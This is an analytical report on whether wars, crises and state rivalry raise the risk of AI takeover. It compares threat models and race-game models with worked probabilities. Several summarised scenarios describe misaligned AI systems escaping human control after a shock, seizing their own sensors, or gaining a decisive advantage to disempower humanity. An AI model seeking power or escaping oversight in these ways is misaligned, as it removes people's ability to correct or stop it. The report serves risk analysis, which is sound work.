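# How takeoff speed and threat model determine whether human conflict matters for AI takeover

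## The question and the terms it needs

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, either by seizing it or because people hand it over step by step. Most research on the subject examines how capable these systems will become and whether developers can give them the goals they intend. A narrower question is whether wars, crises and rivalry between states make a takeover more likely, make it less likely, or hardly affect it.

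People disagree about whether human conflict would matter in an AI takeover. Some think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more able than any human at nearly everything, would win whether or not humans were fighting one another when it arrived. Others think war is how humans would lose control, because governments at war hand weapons and decisions to machines that nobody has checked properly. Often the first group is picturing a single system too strong for human opposition to matter, while the second is picturing many weaker systems that get their power from people under pressure. Both can be right about the event they have in mind. A threat model is a description of how a takeover would come about, including which systems are involved, how fast it happens and which human failures contribute.

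The two pictures can also overlap. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described such a case in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that a takeover by one AI might look from outside like a third world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them or manipulating events behind the scenes, and in charge once the fighting stopped. The war would not necessarily be a cause of the takeover, since peace would have prevented it only if the AI had no other route to power.

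### More conflict or less

The useful comparison is therefore between two versions of the same world, one with more conflict between states and one with less. Both start with the same technology, the same companies and the same governments. The tenser version then runs its course with whatever follows from the tension: secrecy, military budgets, perhaps a destroyed chip factory. Writing P for probability, the net effect of conflict is

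P(takeover, given more conflict) − P(takeover, given less conflict).

If the chance of takeover were 10% in the calmer version and 13% in the tenser one (invented figures), the net effect would be an increase of three percentage points. That total could combine a five-point increase through one threat model with a two-point decrease through another.

Perfect harmony is the wrong baseline for judging whether conflict matters. A humanity that agreed on everything might never build a dangerous AI, but no government can bring that about, and we can infer little from it about the effects of a ceasefire or a trade agreement. Reducing conflict also does not necessarily lead to restraint, since companies in two friendly countries can race each other for customers.

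"Conflict" here covers three things. War is organised armed fighting between states. An interstate crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a heightened danger of war and have little time to decide. Peacetime rivalry is long competition for military, economic or technological advantage without fighting or an acute confrontation. These can have opposite effects. War can destroy the factories and power stations that AI depends on, while rivalry tends to fund more of them. A crisis may not change what gets built or destroyed, but it may still leave an official ten minutes to accept or reject an AI system's advice.

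### Misalignment, speed and advantage

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This definition excludes much of what people fear from AI in war. A targeting system that helps a government destroy a city is doing what its users want, and the destruction is not a takeover. A takeover can also happen without violence, if officials and managers hand so many decisions to misaligned systems that people can no longer change course.

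Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom, as Grace summarises him in *Superintelligence 6*, calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. He models the process with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. After crossover, optimization power grows with the system's intelligence. If the two grow in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold,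 would take ten months at one doubling a month or a decade at one a year. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace was not persuaded, and the step she found most controversial is the assumption that progress either explodes before crossover or reaches crossover soon after human level.

A timeline, unlike takeoff speed, is the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035. Superintelligence might follow within a week or in 2060. The timeline to human-level AI would be the same in both cases, but the takeoff speeds would be very different. People often confuse timelines with takeoff speeds, which is a problem when asking whether conflict matters, because an event that delays the start of takeoff by five years may not change its speed.

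The word "fast" also has more than one definition. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) call a scenario fast if AI abilities make a sudden jump, much bigger than past progress would suggest. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they take. A rise over several months that starts with such a jump is therefore fast by Clarke and Martin's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

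The last two terms describe an AI's strength. An AI has a decisive advantage if it can defeat all opposition combined. Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that this depends on the agent's situation, because technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. A partial advantage is superiority that is dangerous but too small to defeat a united humanity.

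The two are hard to tell apart in advance, even in a case as well documented as the first atomic bombs. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year of its monopoly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942 and survived, and that losing a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace added that, whatever the country as a whole could do, any small group inside the United States would have struggled to take over the world this way. If the second reader was right, the bomb gave a partial advantage, and the outcome would have depended on who allied with whom.

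### Four families of threat model

In the first family of scenarios, one system goes from human level to a decisive advantage before anyone can organise a response. In these scenarios, relations between governments matter most before the system exists, if they matter at all.

A second family also has one leading system, but its advantage is partial. It can do great harm and perhaps win if its opponents stay divided or some of them help it. The definition sets no duration, so an AI could hold this partial advantage for a week on the way to a decisive one, or for years.

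The third is gradual loss of control, which involves no seizure of power and doesn't require any single AI to plan it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that human influence over society's main systems could erode without any single transformative advance in AI and without openly hostile machines. In this scenario, AI takes over labour and economic decisions, then much of culture, then the work of the state, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them.

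In the fourth family, several powerful AI systems, or several owners of such systems, compete and none is dominant. Rival states may each field their own systems. These systems may bargain with one another or fight, and humans may be partners or bystanders.

Real scenarios combine features of these families. Clarke and Martin collected seven prominent ones and sorted them by speed, the number of systems that take over, and the kind of misalignment involved. This report replaces the kind of misalignment with whether AI seizes power or is given it, because that distinction matters more for the effect of human conflict. It uses "slow" and "fast" as Clarke and Martin do, not as Bostrom does.

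| Scenario | What happens | Speed | Systems | Power seized or given | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | One AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and overpowers it. | Fast | One | Seized | Fast rise |
| Flash economy | Several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the Earth among themselves and run whole industries until humans can no longer survive. | Fast | Several | Given, then defended against humans | Several systems |
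| What failure looks like, part 1 | Systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for human aims, such as fewer reported crimes, spread through society while people slowly lose influence. | Slow | Many | Given | Gradual loss |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | People patch one failure after another in systems that aim to make the world look good, until the systems seize their own sensors and disempower everyone. | Slow | Many | Given, then seized | Gradual loss that ends in seizure |
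| Production Web | Systems that maximise output link up into an economy that consumes the resources humans live on. | Slow | Many | Given, then beyond recall | Gradual loss through several systems |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Systems with unintended goals behave well until a shock leaves society vulnerable, and then escape human control. | Slow | Many | Given, then seized | Several systems, each with a partial advantage |
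| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | One AI among many buys more computing hardware, pulls ahead of its rivals and defeats all opposition. | Slow | One, out of many | Seized | Partial advantage that becomes decisive |

Only "What failure looks like, part 2", a scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, includes human conflict at the moment of takeover. Clarke and Martin list a conflict between states, a natural disaster and a serious cyberattack as shocks that could make the loss of control irreversible. They also note that systems could take control without any such shock if they were capable enough when they acted. In the other slow scenarios, conflict can enter earlier, as one possible reason people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, though commercial competition might be reason enough.

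Clarke and Martin also report a survey that asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and to assign probabilities to the possible causes. On average, respondents gave 16% to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 18% to part 1 of Christiano's story and 16% to part 2. They gave a combined 26% to war and misuse of AI, which involve no takeover, and the rest to other causes. These opinions date from 2021 or a little before and concern something that has never happened. But respondents gave almost equal probability to three threat models in which human conflict plays very different roles, so a researcher who answers the question with only one of them in mind ignores most of what colleagues were worried about.

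### Slow machines and sudden harm

Even if AI improves slowly, the harm may come suddenly and leave little time to react. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive path to catastrophe from an accumulative one. On the decisive path, a single superintelligence causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. On the accumulative path, smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society's ability to recover, each making the next one worse, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

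She illustrates the second path with a story set in 2040. Manipulated media have destroyed public trust, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. A cyberattack that uses AI then hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down the financial markets, riots follow, governments turn inward, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The conditions for the collapse develop over years, but the collapse itself is quick by comparison. Rivalry between the blocs helps make the world economy fragile before the attack, and the wars that follow make recovery harder.

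The speed of takeoff and the suddenness of harm can therefore vary separately. Brain-in-a-box has a fast takeoff and sudden harm. In the flash economy, the machines become superintelligent within months, but the first year seems wonderful to the people living through it, and the resources people need run down only later. Christiano's part 1 has a slow takeoff and slow harm, while his part 2, like the story of 2040, has a slow takeoff and sudden harm. A government watching only for a jump in AI ability would miss the danger in both of Christiano's cases.

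Kasirzadeh's story is a thought experiment. It shows that such a path is coherent but doesn't measure how likely it is. The story ends with civilisation collapsing, which counts as an AI takeover only if AI systems hold power over whatever remains.

### Why the question is live in 2026

States already compete over AI, and researchers disagree about how such competition would affect the scenarios above. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes an American administration that regards its technology industry as critical to leadership in AI and continued military dominance, and a Chinese state that puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. He also cites recent scenarios of a conflict between the two countries over AI. But he mainly criticises accounts of gradual loss, such as those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. In his view, they show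 a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because every feedback they describe makes matters worse. He is chiefly concerned with social conflict between movements and institutions, both within countries and across borders. He infers its importance from the history of other technologies, which is suggestive at best for AI. His objection still applies to states, because a frightened government might give its AI systems more power to keep up with a rival, or take power away because it no longer trusts what they would do in a war.

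## Conflict before and after a dangerous AI exists

An upstream effect of conflict changes whether, when and how carefully people build and deploy dangerous AI. A downstream effect changes whether a misaligned AI that already exists succeeds in taking control. For example, a frightened government might give its AI systems more power before any of them is dangerous (an upstream effect) or after one has begun to act against it (a downstream effect).

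Conflict has an upstream effect when a defence ministry skips six months of testing because it fears that a rival will finish first. It has a downstream effect when two governments at war refuse to share evidence that an AI has broken into both their networks. A conflict that begins before the AI exists can also have downstream effects. For example, two states might break off contact in 2030 and therefore fail to agree on a joint shutdown in 2034, when a misaligned AI is already acting.

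### The risk as a product

Let M be the probability that people deploy a misaligned and dangerous system, and S the probability that the system then takes control. The probability of takeover is

P = M × S.

"Deploy" here covers public release, use inside the company that built the system, theft, and escape from a test. Under a narrower definition, an AI that broke out of a laboratory could take over the world without counting towards M. A misaligned AI can't take control before it is in a position to act, so under the broad definition the equation is just the rule for conditional probability. Any theory of conflict has to be added separately, through claims about how much conflict changes M and S.

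Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a longer chain of the same kind. It runs through six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. Powerful AI systems that can plan and act become feasible to build.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways.
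5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a rough probability and arrived at about 5% overall. Claims 1 to 4 correspond loosely to M and claim 5 to S, while claim 6 concerns how bad the outcome would be. In this longer chain, rivalry between states most obviously affects the incentives in claim 2, and a war could affect claim 5.

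### Two cases with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that conflict makes developers less careful and raises M from 0.20 to 0.26. In one case the AI quickly gains a decisive advantage and human division barely helps it, while in the other it has only a partial advantage and human division helps it a good deal.

| Case | M | S | P | Increase in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rise | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.190 → 0.250 | 0.060 |
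| Partial advantage | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.060 → 0.117 | 0.057 |

In the fast case, the change in M alone raises P from 0.190 to 0.247, and the change in S adds less than 0.003, so almost the whole increase is upstream. In the partial-advantage case, the change in M raises P from 0.060 to 0.078, and the change in S then raises it to 0.117, so about two thirds of the increase is downstream.

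The two-thirds figure depends on counting the change in M first. If S changed first, it would raise P from 0.060 to 0.090, only a little over half of the total increase. The order matters because the two changes multiply each other. Counting M first is natural, since people build a system before anyone fights it, but it is still a convention.

We can avoid the convention by removing one effect at a time. In the partial-advantage case, an agreement that restored normal care in development but left the states as divided as before would lower P from 0.117 to 0.090. A joint defence that worked despite the rivalry, but came too late to prevent the rushed development, would lower it to 0.078. In the fast case, the agreement would lower P from 0.250 to 0.192, and the joint defence only to 0.247. Joint defence therefore helps more than the agreement against the weaker AI, but hardly at all against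 the stronger one.

People who expect a superintelligence to win whatever humans do are making a claim about S. They may be right, but conflict could still matter by raising M. In both of these examples, conflict adds about six percentage points to the risk of takeover. The higher S is, the more an increase in M matters. Each percentage point added to M raises the risk of takeover by 0.95 of a point when S is 0.95, but by 0.30 of a point when S is 0.30. Conflict would be irrelevant only if it also had no effect on M, perhaps because companies would build the same system with the same care in a friendlier world.

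Conflict could also lower M, for instance if a war destroyed the factories that make AI chips. In the partial-advantage case, where S rises by half, M would have to fall by a third, from 0.20 to about 0.13, to cancel that increase. In the fast case, a fall from 0.20 to 0.198 would be enough. If the AI would win with or without conflict, the net effect of conflict therefore depends almost entirely on how it changes M, which models of AI races are designed to predict.

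### Why people would keep deploying dangerous systems

Fast and slow scenarios also need different explanations of human behaviour. In a brain-in-a-box scenario, competitive pressure (the incentive to keep building or deploying AI despite the danger) hardly matters after deployment, because the AI takes over before anyone has time to weigh the benefits of keeping it. Pressure may still explain why the system exists, since its developers could have been racing for profit or military power. It might even explain the release. A state facing defeat could release an untested system as a last resort, in the spirit of mutually assured destruction. This would still be an upstream effect, even though it would happen in the middle of a war.

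In slow scenarios, misaligned systems are in use for years. People notice failures and try to fix them, and several of the stories include accidents serious enough to serve as warnings. Lack of time can explain a failed response in a fast scenario, but not in a slow one, where companies and governments carry on and respond too weakly despite having time. The usual explanation is strong competitive pressure.

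The clearer the warnings are, the stronger the pressure must be for people to carry on despite them. Part 1 of Christiano's story has few visible disasters, so ordinary commercial advantage may be enough. In the Production Web, people can see that they are losing control and carry on for years, which takes very strong pressure. Part 2 of Christiano's story also needs strong pressure, because the systems do real damage before the final shock. If the pressure is weaker and people make better decisions, a takeover requires systems that are more capable or harder to correct.

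History offers evidence both for and against the plausibility of pressure that strong. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have brought a temporary advantage, which suggests that even bitter rivals hold back from a technology they know to be catastrophic. But industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change in the 1960s. The nuclear comparison fits AI best if the harm has a clear precedent, follows quickly from the decision and is nearly certain beforehand, while the climate comparison fits best if the profits come early and the harm comes late and falls largely on other people. By these criteria, most of the slow scenarios look more like climate change, at least until the accidents become large.

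In most of these stories, though, the pressure comes from profit rather than conflict between states. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a race that began between OpenAI and DeepMind, then drew in Anthropic, and in 2023 became a contest among the world's largest companies. He worries that developers in such a race will cut corners on safety to win. Better relations between the US and China might therefore remove less of the risk than these stories' need for strong pressure at first suggests.

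Rivalry between states probably adds most to the risk of AI takeover where a government would otherwise have stepped in. A government can order all the companies under its authority to stop at once, so none of them has to fear losing to the others, but no authority can do the same for two rival governments.

### A slow rise to a decisive advantage

"Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" describes a useful test case, because the scenario starts like a slow takeoff and ends like a fast one. The project that pulls ahead was probably racing for military or economic dominance, so competitive pressure matters throughout its rise. Once its lead is decisive, the state of the rest of the world hardly matters, including whether the other AI systems are aligned.

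To see what this does to the numbers, divide S into two steps. Let L be the probability that a deployed misaligned system gains a decisive lead, and W the probability that it wins once it has one, so that

P = M × L × W.

Suppose conflict moves M as before and W only from 0.95 to 0.96, but raises L from 0.30 to 0.45 because rival states cannot agree to limit how much hardware the leading project buys. P then rises from 0.057 to 0.112. Humans have about as little chance of winning the final confrontation as they do against the brain in a box, but the risk still nearly doubles, mostly because of the rise in L. The claim that other people's conflicts are irrelevant holds here only after the AI has its lead.

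Conflict might also lower L. Rivals that spy on and copy one another could stay too close for any of them to get far ahead, while an alliance that pools its chips could create a project that no other can match. The rise in L was invented for the example, so it needs separate support. But the example shows that speed is only a rough guide to whether downstream effects matter. It is more useful to ask whether there is a period after deployment when people could still stop the AI if they acted together.

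### Great power war as a risk factor

Researchers who study existential risk call something that works in this indirect way an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), following Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), defines this as a situation or event that can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe, even if it would not be one itself. The standard example is a great power war, a war between the most powerful states. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* uses "security factor" for something that lowers the probability. In the terms used above, conflict is a risk factor for takeover if M × S is higher with it than without it. The term does not distinguish between effects on M and effects on S.

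In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He guessed that roughly a tenth of this risk, or about 1.7 percentage points, would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not go to war in that time. Great power war would then contribute more risk than most of the individual dangers he examined.

This figure can't be applied to AI takeover, because it covers every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and Ord did not say how much of it involves AI. Even his separate estimate for unaligned AI is hard to interpret. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which he distinguishes an AI seizing control from a slow slide into a future that AI controls, and finds it unclear whether the estimate includes the slide.

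If we *knew* there would be no war, we would also learn about other things that affect the risk from AI. When Ord later revisited his estimates, he separated changes in risk that human action causes from changes that come from learning something new. Cutting carbon emissions lowers the danger from climate change, while finding out that the climate is less sensitive to carbon only shows that the danger was always smaller than we thought. Learning that the great powers will keep the peace for a century would partly be a discovery of this second kind, because it would suggest sensible leaders and working institutions, which would make AI safer even apart from the absence of war. So a tenth may be too much to attribute to preventing wars. It may also be too little for conflict as a whole, since a century without a great power war could still be full of rivalry and crises.

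80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, a guide for people choosing a career, estimates about a one in three chance of a great power war before 2050, and a 0.05% to 2% chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe within the next century. The second estimate excludes war's contribution to other dangers. In the guide's example, international coordination breaks down, and this leads someone to deploy a catastrophically dangerous AI by accident. This indirect risk is the relevant one here, and it could be smaller or larger than the direct risk.

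The guide's best evidence concerns rivalry without war. The number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, although the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. 80,000 Hours suggests that tension could likewise lead countries to neglect safety to develop AI faster. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly argues that cooperation between countries and AI laboratories may depend on a peaceful climate, and that a breakdown in relations could increase technological competition even without war.

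The Cold War is reasonable evidence that rivals build dangerous technologies and keep building them. It is weaker evidence about M, because a warhead has no goals and both governments got the weapons they wanted. These arguments are mostly about upstream effects. They give some reason to expect conflict to raise M, but they don't show by how much, and they provide little evidence about whether a divided humanity would lose to an AI that a united one could defeat.

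### Where the product breaks down

P = M × S applies only if there is a moment when deployment is over and the struggle for control begins, and a gradual loss of control has no such moment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, considers what people could do against sudden and gradual loss of control. On the sudden path, the main safeguard is to halt development in time. On the gradual path, early intervention is difficult because the path starts with AI that is good at many tasks, which people want. Much of the response Chin describes therefore comes later, and concerns how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

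Chin compares the gradual path to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices fell and recovered in under half an hour, at one point losing almost a trillion dollars of market value. The move to automated trading behind the crash had taken years. Asking on which day someone deployed the dangerous system would be pointless, because the trouble came from many programs reacting to one another.

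In a gradual scenario, whether the effects of conflict count as upstream or downstream depends on where we draw the line for deployment. If deployment is complete when the first misaligned systems enter ordinary use, M is close to 1 and nearly every effect is downstream. If it is complete only on the last date when people could still have taken power back, S is 1 by definition and every effect is upstream, even though the events are the same. For gradual loss, it makes more sense to ask how conflict in a given year changes how much control people hand over and how easily they could recover it.

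The product can also mislead when there is a clear moment of deployment. A government in a hurry might deploy a weaker system than it would have with more time, which raises M and lowers S. Or it might connect the system to its weapons from the start, which raises S. Both effects are upstream because they come from decisions about how to deploy the system, but they still change S.

Conflict may also change which threat model comes true. In the calmer versions of the two invented cases, M is 0.20 in both, while S is 0.95 for the fast rise and 0.30 for the partial advantage. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall risk is 0.125. If rivalry raises the probability of the fast rise to 70% but changes nothing within either case, the risk rises to 0.151. The whole increase comes from rivalry changing, before the AI exists, which kind of AI people will face. Anyone who looked only at the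 averages would see M unchanged and S up from 0.625 to 0.755, and would wrongly conclude that conflict had helped the AI win its fight. M and S are therefore safe to use only within one threat model at a time.

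## How rivalry changes the care taken in building AI

Rivalry can affect how carefully developers build AI, so it can matter even if no human opposition could stop the finished system. Researchers usually model this as a race in which whoever finishes first gains a great deal and precautions slow everyone down. These models mostly describe peacetime rivalry and represent war only indirectly, as a stronger wish not to lose.

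### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

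A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Rivalry between states enters the model mainly through e.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead by D. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the front-runner win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore overtakes unless

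s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The front-runner wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. For a lead of 0.2 it works out as follows.

| Enmity e | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

At e = 0.4, for example, the laggard would have to go below 0.3 to overtake. Winning would then be worth 0.3, the same as losing (0.6 × 0.5), so the laggard has no reason to try.

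The front-runner in this model would choose complete safety if it were alone, so all of the risk comes from having a hostile rival close behind. With a lead of 0.5, it could maintain a safety level of 0.5 even at full enmity. Once enmity (e) has fallen to 0.2, the front-runner is already completely safe, so better relations don't help further. That last result rests on the optimistic assumption that complete safety is available to anyone willing to go slowly enough.

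A disaster in the model isn't necessarily a takeover. But if the first AI rises fast and nobody can stop it, nearly all of the risk of disaster is a risk of takeover, and 1 − s roughly corresponds to M, the probability that people deploy a misaligned and dangerous system.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

The most surprising result in the paper is that knowledge can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They draw each capability at random between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

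| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether dropping a precaution would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks and the strong ones don't, so danger usually arises only when every team is weak. If they know every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second-place team is close behind. As µ rises, a close second becomes less likely, but the chance that every team is weak falls much faster.

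In exceptional cases, the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, it is 78%, compared with 67% when everyone's capability is known. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

Rivalry between states would change several of these things at once. It raises e, which always adds risk in the model. It also tends to make projects secret, which often lowers risk, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Spying would undo the secrecy, and a government might merge its companies into one national project. In the bottom row of the table, five moderately friendly teams face a 45% risk and two fully hostile ones face 42%, so a rivalry that turned five companies into two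 national projects could leave the risk roughly unchanged. The finding that rivalry reduces care therefore holds most clearly when the number of teams and what they know stay the same.

### When a state would rather pause

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. This is a strange assumption if the disaster might kill everyone, including the winners. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, drop it. Their model has two states, each of which either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. It has four main variables:

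- Δ, the front-runner's lead in capability.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all).
- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ, uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the system, which makes a lead count for less.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing carries none. Racing also makes a state faster. If the two states are level, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

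Which choices are stable then depends on how large C is. Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", and their formulas give the following ranges when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race. | Level states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. | Level states, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
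| Safe Harmony | Both pause. | Level states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races. | Lead of 0.2, C from about 1.4 to 3.6 |

So a state that thinks losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good prefers to pause if an equally matched rival will pause too, but races if it expects the rival to race. If it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad, it pauses whatever the rival does. A smaller prize makes a state more willing to pause. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for pausing if the rival pauses drops from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing regardless drops from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers both thresholds, to 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2 and W is 1.

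Subversion, in which the laggard races while the front-runner pauses, is the most troubling result for people who want the leading country to set an example. With a lead of 0.2, the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both paused. If the laggard races instead, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. It will do so unless it fears catastrophe a good deal, and the front-runner's caution makes racing more attractive.

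The 15% figure deserves less confidence than the thresholds calculated from it. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which, for example, 38% to 51% of AI researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Those surveys cover the total danger from advanced AI, but the model's figure should cover only the danger that racing adds. If a pause slowed development as much but left a 5% risk, states would choose it only if they feared catastrophe more.

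They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These show that the subject has entered politics, but a government gives up little by signing a declaration. Its signature is almost no evidence of whether it thinks losing control would be half as bad as a safe win would be good, or ten times as bad. In the model, those two beliefs lead to opposite policies.

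### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, and races only out of fear that it won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

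Katzke and Futerman start from the belief of racing's supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be extraordinarily dangerous, since it could defeat the armies of the great powers. Losing control would also be more likely. To get decisively ahead of every rival, including rivals with advanced AI of their own, a system would probably have to improve extremely quickly, and its builders would have little time to develop ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman add the dangers that the great powers would go to war and that whoever controls the system would take over their own country. They conclude that a rational state should prefer that nobody build it.

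They illustrate this with invented payoffs. On the reading that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is above one in nine, so inspections of data centres could miss a lot and still be useful. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to one half. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no level of trust would make restraint the better choice.

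Fear of an uncontrollable AI doesn't guarantee restraint either, as Katzke and Futerman show. In their example, the United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, so its leaders knowingly accept the smaller risk and build the system.

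In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing by revising its payoffs one at a time. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive tasks. The payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because such a race makes catastrophes more likely. It then lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects and even building the first AGI may not bring domination.

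With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice if the rival's choice is fixed, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their case against it on how one state's choice affects the other's. They argue that a state that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while a state that holds back can still offer agreements or threaten to respond. Suppose a rival would hold back with a probability of 30% if a state raced. If their numbers are taken literally, which they advise against, restraint would be the better choice only if it raised that probability to at least 53%. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

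A state's influence depends partly on whether its rival is already racing. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd if it were racing. Both assessments could be wrong if there are secret programmes. But if they are right, the two countries can still avoid a race, and American talk of winning one could help to start it.

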